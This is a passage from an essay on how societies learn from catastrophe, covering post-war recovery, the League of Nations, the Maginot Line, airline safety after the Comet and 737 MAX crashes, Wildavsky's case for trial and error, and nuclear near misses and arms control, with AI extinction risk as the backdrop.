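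Survivors also needed resources from less damaged areas while they rebuilt. Japanese cities could rely on farms that still produced food, railways that still ran and a countryside that had taken in their refugees. Vietnam's government moved resources to the damaged areas, and by 1985 the more heavily bombed provinces were getting about 50 per cent more state investment per person than the others. A government can do this only if it still functions and some of its provinces have resources to spare.

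The United States also gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, which paid for food, fuel and machinery that Europeans lacked the dollars to buy. Industrial output in most of the receiving countries was already near or above its pre-war level when the plan began, so the aid probably sped up the recovery more than it caused it. Japan was outside the plan but received American food and other supplies during the occupation. The United States could afford this aid because its economy had grown during the war, which had barely touched its mainland.

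A catastrophe that struck everywhere at once would leave no undamaged hinterland or foreign donors to help with rebuilding. Land, rivers and natural harbours would remain, along with many books and machines. Skills would survive only with the people who had them, and those people would have to feed themselves and find one another without a working state to organise them. Bostrom may be right that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse. Trains ran through Hiroshima again within days of the bomb, but that is not evidence for his view, because the city had an undamaged hinterland.

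### The League of Nations

After the First World War, the victors tried seriously to prevent another. Many of their leaders believed that Europe had stumbled into war in the summer of 1914, when five weeks of secret diplomacy, ultimatums and mobilisation turned an assassination into a general war. The victors set up the League of Nations in 1920 to slow such a crisis down. Its members promised to submit dangerous disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the decision before going to war. If one member broke the promise, the rest were supposed to cut off trade with it immediately.

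The League of Nations' attempts to delay war worked in some small conflicts. When Greek troops invaded Bulgaria in 1925, pressure from the League got them to withdraw within days. A delay helps governments that do not want a war, but it does little to stop a government that has decided on conquest. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after the other members refused to recognise the result. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. League members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, partly because Britain and France hoped to keep Mussolini from allying with Hitler.

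It is hard to tell how much the League's design was to blame. The United States never joined, and the Council generally needed unanimity to act. But the members already had the power to impose an oil embargo in 1935 and chose not to use it. A better understanding of why war broke out in 1914 would not have helped governments that were unwilling to accept the burdens of enforcing their own rules.

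### The Maginot Line

France drew a military lesson from the same war. It had lost about 1.4 million soldiers, many of them in attacks on trenches that machine guns and artillery made almost impossible to take, and Germany had far more people. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts with underground railways and air conditioning, so that a smaller French army could hold the border while the rest of the country mobilised. The line was strongest along the German border and much weaker opposite Belgium, where French commanders planned to meet the main German attack with their best mobile troops.

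The Ardennes, a region of hills and forest, lay between the two. The French command expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would leave time to bring up reserves. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that uses the Line as an analogy for AI, gives this estimate. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, sent most of its tanks through the Ardennes and crossed the river Meuse on 13 May. A week later German troops reached the Channel and cut off the armies that had advanced into Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

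The French plan was more sensible than its reputation suggests. Germany originally planned to make its main attack through Belgium, and its generals changed the plan only a few months before the invasion. Most of the large forts held out until the armistice. The French commanders' serious mistake was to expect a war at the pace of 1918, with days to study each development and respond. German units with tanks, radios and close air support moved faster than French orders could. *Irretrievability* points out that the French military had also ignored war games in which Germany came through the Ardennes.

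Britain's pandemic planners later made a similar mistake when they prepared for influenza but faced a coronavirus. France's problem was harder because its opponent could look at the defences and choose another route, and experience of one attack is a poor guide to the next when the attacker is also learning.

France got a second chance after its defeat, though French forces could not have won it alone. The defeat ended the Third Republic, the country's government since 1870, but Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were still fighting, and Allied armies liberated France in 1944.

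### Two explanations for the peace since 1945

The great powers have not fought another world war. Optimists say this is because leaders learned better lessons after the second war than after the first. The founders of the United Nations tried to correct the League's faults by bringing in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and by giving a Security Council the power to make decisions that bind every member. In western Europe, six countries agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed this to make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The two countries had fought three wars in seventy years. They have fought none since, and each would now lose a great deal if they stopped trading.

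Sceptics reply that none of this explains the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, which traded little with each other and shared no common market. The usual explanation is fear of nuclear war, and several near misses suggest that luck also played a part. The United Nations cannot act against its most powerful members, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Trade is not a reliable safeguard either, since Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being among each other's largest trading partners. Even European integration took place under American military protection.

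The explanations may each be right about different countries. Institutions and trade probably did more to reconcile France and Germany, while nuclear weapons probably did more to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union.

Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought one another in about seven wars, from the Crimean War to the Second World War. If such wars had kept breaking out at random at the same rate, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 1 per cent. The chance would be about 2 per cent if one counts from the end of the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. Wars between great powers have therefore probably become less likely. But only two of the seven were world wars, and at that rate an 81-year gap would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time. The peace since 1945 is still too short to show that a third world war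 has become less likely.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset was more careful in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), which models wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calculated that the post-war peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from a lucky run. Even then, its cause would be hard to identify, because the atomic bomb, the United Nations and the European coal and steel treaty all arrived within about six years.

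## Commercial aviation: safety learned from accidents

Changes in airline safety are much easier to measure than changes in the risk of world war, because people fly so often and there have been only two world wars. Jet airliners made about 998 million flights between 1959 and 2025 and had 645 fatal accidents, which killed about 31,700 people, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Investigators looked for the causes, and manufacturers, airlines and governments used the findings to prevent similar crashes.

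### How much safer flying has become

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and averages their accident rates over ten years, because a single year's rate can be misleading.

| Generation | Examples | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Comet, Boeing 707 | 1981 | 2.45 |
| Second | Boeing 727, early 747s | late 2000s | 1.11 |
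| Third | Boeing 757, most 737s | 2025 | 0.14 |
| Fourth | Airbus A320, Boeing 787 | 2025 | 0.04 |

In 2025, all jets together had 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, or about one in 12 million. First-generation jets still had about one in 400,000 in the 1970s, although Boeing notes that accident rates had already fallen dramatically during their first decade.

The 2025 rate depends on which accidents and aircraft are counted. Airbus and Boeing exclude the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed just after take-off that June, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Including it would raise Airbus's rate to 0.11 per million flights. The United Nations' aviation agency counted four fatal accidents and also calculated a rate of 0.11, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. The airlines' trade association,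 IATA (2026), which also counts propeller aircraft, reported eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million. IATA counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

Airbus attributes much of the improvement in safety to equipment that helps prevent particular kinds of crash. Third-generation jets have better navigation displays and a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and their rate of flying into terrain under full control was 87 per cent lower than the second generation's. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond its limits, and their rate of losing control in flight was 91 per cent lower than the third generation's. Airbus has an interest in this explanation, since its aircraft make most fourth-generation flights. Training,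 airports and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so these rates don't show how much of the improvement came from the equipment.

Airbus's accident figures exclude sabotage, terrorism and military attacks. They therefore show how well people have learned from accidents, but they show little about opponents who adapt, such as the German army that went around the Maginot Line.

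### The Comet

In May 1952, the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It flew at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50 per cent more pressure than theirs. On each flight, the cabin's metal skin stretched as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it descended. Repeated stretching can crack metal under a load it would easily bear once, which engineers call fatigue.

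De Havilland knew it was going beyond existing experience. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and the company tested for twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both de Havilland and the regulators believed that a cabin that could pass this test would not fail from fatigue. Experts began to doubt this in 1952, and in 1953 the company pressurised a test section of the cabin about 16,000 more times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The result seemed reassuring because a Comet was expected to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

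By then one Comet had broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court of inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. On 10 January 1954 another broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC, the British state airline, stopped its Comet services at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set British safety requirements, concluded that fire was the most likely cause. It considered fatigue in the wings but had no reason to suspect the cabin, which had done well in the tests.

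The committee had engineers change every part it thought might have failed. The board's chairman assured the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The minister then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, so none could fly.

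Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory in Farnborough, tested a whole cabin for fatigue. They put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. If they had used air, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits without exploding. The water in the tank also supported the weight of the water in the cabin.

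This Comet had already made 1,230 flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, its cabin split at the corner of a window. Algae from the water had stained part of the crack, which showed that the crack had been growing for several cycles before the cabin gave way. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples 900. Aircraft of the same design vary a good deal in how long they last.

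The engineers then attached gauges to the skin to measure how much it stretched. They found that the stress at the edge of a window corner was probably more than 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal, and the squarish windows concentrated stress at the edge.

Meanwhile, the Royal Navy was recovering the Elba wreck from the seabed using underwater television cameras. Engineers used models to work out where the missing pieces should have fallen, and ships found the most important one within hours of moving there. This piece, a section of cabin roof with two small antenna windows, had fatigue cracks. The Science Museum in London now owns it and describes it in *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

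The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, explains in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* why de Havilland's own test section had lasted so long. The company had used the same section for its high-pressure tests, and the extra pressure had changed the metal at the window corners in a way that made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in passenger service had received this treatment, so de Havilland's caution about high pressure had hidden the danger of fatigue.

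In response, British rules from 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Later Comets had oval windows. Boeing and other manufacturers designed their jets so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load. Regulators eventually combined this approach with regular inspections for cracks.

The remedies came too late to save the Comet's sales. An improved version entered service in 1958, but the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8 soon took over the market. Metal fatigue also continued to cause accidents despite the remedies. Those listed by the FAA include the loss of a 707 in 1977 and a 1988 flight on which a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its cabin.

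Still, the 1956 rule used the lesson from two disasters to help prevent more like them. Aircraft designers would still make mistakes, but they now had to check for this one by wearing out a cabin on the ground.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

Four days after a nuclear reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that such accidents do not justify demanding proof of safety in advance. He called that demand "trial without error" because it allows people to try something new only if they can guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Nobody can guarantee this, since there is always another hypothetical danger to rule out. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

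Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a theory of how risk-taking makes life safer. Existing practices have dangers too, and people often discover safer practices only by trying new ones. If a government makes new things expensive to try, people keep the old ones and their dangers. If Britain and America had banned pressurised jets after the Naples crash, for example, passengers would have kept flying in propeller aircraft, and manufacturers might never have built the jets whose accident rates are now so low.

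Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning to do better next time. A passage quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, describes anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". Wildavsky distrusted it because a central authority that guards against the wrong danger exposes everyone to the same mistake, and because anticipation uses up resources that people will need when something unexpected happens. Knowledge, wealth, energy and capable organisations are useful against many kinds of disaster, including those nobody foresaw.

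Wildavsky still saw a need for some anticipation. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond. He wanted people to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been likely to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted a variety of sources in case one failed. In the later book, he still accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better.

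Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedies are effective. Smallpox met these requirements by the time of the global eradication campaign. An AI that might kill everyone would be among the "most dangerous" evils, but experts disagree about how probable that is and have no proven remedy. Wildavsky's theory gives no clear advice about a danger that is too severe to learn about by experience and not yet understood well enough to prevent.

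### Two objections to relying on resilience

Resilience still has advocates in technology policy, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who recommend it for AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* drew on *Searching for Safety*, recommended Wildavsky's work in an online discussion with Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress. Crawford largely agreed with the approach but replied that errors are unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, and that nobody could learn or recover after an existential catastrophe. He thought that the worse the possible harm, the more analysis and planning people need to do first.

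This is Bostrom's objection, from someone generally sympathetic to trial and error. It is also closer to Wildavsky's position than it may seem, since both men make an exception for the worst dangers. In practice, they disagree about which dangers qualify. Wildavsky thought regulators were far too ready to treat ordinary risks as exceptional, and a rule that exempts catastrophes gives opponents of any new technology a reason to call it potentially catastrophic.

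Engineers have made a different objection, which applies even when most people survive. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, argue that society can rebuild a collapsed motorway bridge, and is in that sense resilient, but that this does not make a substantial risk of collapse acceptable. An error that society easily survives may still kill the people on the bridge or ruin a company. Ale and his colleagues also warn that engineers who expect operators to cope with surprises have less reason to analyse failures beforehand, especially when the analysis costs money. They are criticising a school of safety engineering that relies on human ingenuity to keep complicated systems running, but the point applies equally to Wildavsky.

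Wildavsky acknowledged that "Pioneers pay the costs of premature development". The 56 people who died near Elba and Naples had not agreed to test a new kind of cabin, and later passengers received nearly all the benefit. Trial and error is easier to defend when participants know they are in a trial, and when its organisers have already looked for the errors they can find without putting anyone at risk.

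### What made the learning possible

Aviation's safety improvements depended on five conditions: airlines operated many similar flights, each accident did limited damage, investigators could recover the evidence, the investigators were independent of the manufacturer, and governments could enforce a remedy.

Because Comets were so alike, engineers could find the fault by testing one that had not crashed. Large numbers of flights also expose rare faults. With 35 million flights a year, a fault common to all airliners that caused one crash in every five million flights would cause about seven crashes a year, and investigators would soon notice a pattern. In a technology used only a thousand times a year, a fault with the same odds would appear about once in 5,000 years.

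Of the five conditions, limited damage matters most for the argument about AI, because the other four would be of no use after a disaster that killed everyone. The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Ale and colleagues point out that airlines considered the circumstances behind it routine, including a diversion to a small airport and poor visibility. Investigators could still study how these circumstances had combined, and airlines could change how crews speak to controllers and to each other.

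The two Comet wrecks in the Mediterranean show how much accident investigators depend on physical evidence. The aircraft lost near Elba lay about 130 to 180 metres deep, and the navy eventually recovered about 70 per cent of it. The one lost near Naples lay at about 1,000 metres, where salvage was hopeless. The inquiry could not establish why it was lost, and said only that the cause was possibly the same as for the Elba aircraft. Recorders on modern airliners preserve much more information, but someone still has to find them. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, and investigators still do not know why.

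Farnborough's engineers had played almost no part in designing the Comet's cabin. Early in the inquiry they disagreed sharply with de Havilland about what the calculations and tests meant, which might not have happened if the company had investigated itself. International rules now make governments responsible for investigating accidents, but many do it poorly. IATA found that governments had completed reports as the rules require for only 63 per cent of accidents from 2019 to 2023, and for only 19 per cent of those in Africa.

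A good investigation also achieves little unless somebody acts on its findings. In 1954 the British minister could ground every Comet, and regulators could refuse to approve a new design until it passed the right tests.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, met most of these conditions, yet a second crash followed the first within five months. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in that situation. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

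On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. Their written report omitted important details, and the airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning with the fault still there. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Searchers found the flight data recorder within three days. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem, while Boeing worked on new software. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the instructions to control the risk until the software was ready.

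On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. The pilots switched off the stabilizer motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct the stabilizer's position by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators.

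There had been plenty of similar flights, and the first MAX crash killed only the people on one aircraft and left evidence to study. Indonesia's investigators published preliminary findings within a month. But findings could prevent another crash only if someone acted on them in time. In late 2018 the FAA had a good idea of what was wrong with the MAX but did not ground it, whereas the British authorities had grounded the Comets in early 1954 without knowing what was wrong with them.

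Independent oversight had also failed before the crashes. The FAA had delegated much of its safety approval work to Boeing employees, and key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, whereas the Comet inquiry had found that de Havilland followed what was then good engineering practice.

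The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Its revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. According to Boeing, no other MAX had been destroyed in an accident by the end of 2025.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and everyone on board survived. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. This time the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day.

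## Nuclear weapons: prevention tested, recovery untested

Governments have avoided nuclear war without the kind of practice that airlines got from hundreds of crashes. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since, although nine countries now have them. This counts against the critics' claim that history mostly shows people rebuilding after harm, because people have so far prevented nuclear war. But they had more than foresight to guide them, since they had seen what two fairly small bombs did to two cities.

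Nobody has had to recover from a large nuclear war. Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered, but with help from the undamaged areas around them. Since 1945, governments have had a series of near misses, which people can learn from without suffering a disaster. The best known are the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, which ended safely for different reasons.

### The Cuban missile crisis

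In July 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which exiles backed by the United States had tried to invade the year before. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites under construction. The heads of the American armed forces all wanted to bomb the sites and then invade Cuba, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. President John F. Kennedy chose a slower course and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war.

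Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he sent a second letter also demanding that the Americans withdraw their Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

That day, 27 October, was the most dangerous of the crisis. A Soviet missile battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. According to the Historical Association's *Black Saturday* (2010), declared American policy was to respond by attacking at least one such battery. Kennedy did not follow it. He resisted pressure for an immediate strike and insisted several times that a settlement would have to cover the missiles in Turkey, according to the JFK Library. Meanwhile, a U-2 from Alaska on a mission to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests lost its way and entered Soviet airspace, according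 to the Defense Media Network. Soviet and American fighters took off to meet it, and it got home.

Kennedy's restraint mattered more than he knew. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet nuclear warheads had reached Cuba on 4 October and that American intelligence never detected them there. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion.

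The American navy was also hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba. It did not know that one of them, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo, as the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light* reported forty years later. Destroyers dropped small depth charges as a signal to surface. B-59's batteries were running out, and when it surfaced that night, American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on, firing past the boat.

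The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. According to a reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

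Much of this story is second-hand. Some of the most important details come from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov gave his only public account in 1997, when he was the only surviving witness from the tower. He left out the torpedo and his own role, but he did say that a captain in that position might have dived on instinct and assumed he was at war.

That night the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey, as long as this stayed out of the public agreement. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would remove the missiles from Cuba.

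The Cuban missile crisis ended mainly because both leaders had the judgement to make concessions. Set procedures helped less, and one of them, the agreed response to a downed aircraft, could have started a war. Chance mattered most aboard the submarine B-59, where the captain misjudged the situation and a blocked stairway gave another officer, Arkhipov, time to correct him. Three other submarines from the same brigade were at sea without Arkhipov aboard.

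### The false alarm of September 1983

The early 1980s were another tense period. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and in early September 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a South Korean airliner (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from an air force base in Montana, then four more (Russia Matters, *Nuclear Near Miss*, 2018). The satellite system had entered service the year before, although it was not fully ready. It automatically sent its alerts to the General Staff, the Soviet military headquarters. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real.

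Petrov reported that the alarm was false. His training had led him to expect a massive American attack, but the warning system showed only five missiles, and Soviet ground radars had found nothing. He was still partly guessing, and later told RFE/RL that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Investigators found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches. The program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, and programmers then rewrote it.

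In the popular version of this story, Petrov saved the world. The Arms Control Association, for example, repeats his later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that a launch would have needed several more steps:

1. Higher command centres would have assessed the alarm.
2. The General Staff would have called the country's leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
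3. The leaders could then have issued a "preliminary command". In peacetime Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command would have connected the system.
4. The General Staff would have waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. Only then could the leaders have ordered a launch, and they could still have decided against it.

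Soviet planners had considered launching on a warning alone and rejected it. Their radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. The planners were also confident that enough missiles would survive an attack to retaliate, so they felt little pressure to fire first. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

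Chatham House concludes that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, which would have readied Soviet forces for a launch order during a very tense autumn. But procedure was the main safeguard in 1983. Unlike Kennedy's restraint, it did not depend on who was in office, and it was designed in advance, without a nuclear war to learn from. Podvig warns that few documents on such incidents are available, so part of this account rests on memoirs and interviews.

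The same safeguard may not exist everywhere. American plans have long allowed a president to launch before any warhead lands. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned the option of responding to reliable data about an incoming missile attack. Podvig thinks the underlying procedures have probably changed little, however.

### What governments learned

Kennedy and Khrushchev learned quickly from the Cuban missile crisis. Some of their messages had taken many hours to arrive, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted from two contradictory letters. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts how the two governments fixed this. Someone had suggested a direct link between the capitals as early as 1958, but nothing came of it. The United States proposed one in December 1962, two months after the crisis, and the two countries signed an agreement on 20 June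 1963. The White House (1963) called the agreement a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The hotline, at first a pair of teletype machines, began working that August.

The hotline got its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. Some messages made matters worse. When Israel kept advancing into Syria, the Soviet premier used the hotline to threaten military action, and President Johnson moved an American fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that leaders can send threats through a hotline as easily as reassurance. A hotline also connects only leaders, so in 1962 it would have spared Kennedy some guesswork but could not have reached the frightened captain of B-59.

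In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) attributes the ban to protests about the health and environmental effects of testing, so it was partly a response to harm that had already happened. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to warn each other about missile launches that might look like an attack. Later arms control treaties and the end of the Cold War helped shrink the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today.

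Warnings do not always reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for the possible start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his portable nuclear command system. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not been passed on to the radar crews.

Secrecy has also slowed learning. When an airliner crashes, investigators publish their findings, and rival manufacturers can use them. The Soviet submarine commanders hid the incident on B-59 for almost 40 years, so the American navy could not learn how the crew had interpreted its signals. The 1983 alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's influential designers. An officer who saw this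 had good reason not to report faults.

### Arms control in late 2026

Most of the formal limits have lapsed or stalled. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits. His administration wants a new agreement that includes China, the article reports, but as of December no negotiations were under way with either country.

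The American position has some logic, since China is expanding its arsenal and New START did not cover it. But China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and its chief disarmament official said in April that it had no interest in the multilateral talks Washington proposed. He spoke at a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. It was the third such conference in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite a sentence about Iran as an important reason for the failure. They also report that the treaty's five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked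 together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2017. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Neither they nor China is bound by the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same thing 41 years earlier (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).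 In 2022 their countries, along with Britain and France, endorsed the eventual goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

Toby Ord's point about the sting of the last error may apply here. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow within eight months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened them both. Today's leaders were children during the crisis or have only read about it.

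### How much 81 years can prove

If the probability of nuclear war were the same every year, call it *r*, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be (1 − *r*) to the power of 81. The highest rate that would still give such a run at least a 5 per cent chance is:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

This figure, 3.6 per cent a year, is a 95 per cent upper bound. The true rate could be higher, but the peace since 1945 would then be surprisingly lucky. A rate of 3.6 per cent a year would add up to a large risk over several decades.

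| Probability of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97.5% |

The lowest rate in the table would mean that governments have managed the danger fairly well, while the highest would make a nuclear war within a century almost certain and mean that the world has been lucky. Eighty-one years is too short a time to distinguish between them. Counting instead from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a nuclear war between two armed sides became possible, gives a bound of 3.8 per cent.

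The selection effect that Bostrom described distorts the evidence about nuclear war less than the evidence about extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who would know that a war had happened.

The assumption of a constant rate is a more serious weakness, because it is plainly false. Kennedy later put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, that fortnight alone carried as much risk as 11 years at 3.6 per cent. Uneven risk matters little when describing the past, since 3.6 per cent still works as an upper bound on the *average* yearly risk since 1945. It matters more when projecting that rate forward, because the number of nuclear powers, their weapons and the treaties between them have all changed, and the coming century need not resemble the average of the past eight decades. The 97.5 per cent figure shows how high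 the risk could be while remaining consistent with the record, and should not be read as a forecast.

### Two ways to read a near miss

Because the absence of war proves so little, much of the argument is about the near misses. Optimists can say that they all ended without a nuclear explosion, as one would expect from a system with several layers of protection, where one layer sometimes fails and the next one holds. Podvig's account of 1983 supports this view, because the Soviet Union would still have waited for explosions even if Petrov had been wrong.

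Pessimists answer that some safeguards held only by accident. General George Butler, who took charge of American strategic nuclear forces in 1991, credited the escape from nuclear war to "skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention played the largest part. Miller writes that "some combination of deft handling and dumb luck" seemed to have averted a nuclear conflict during the Cuban crisis.

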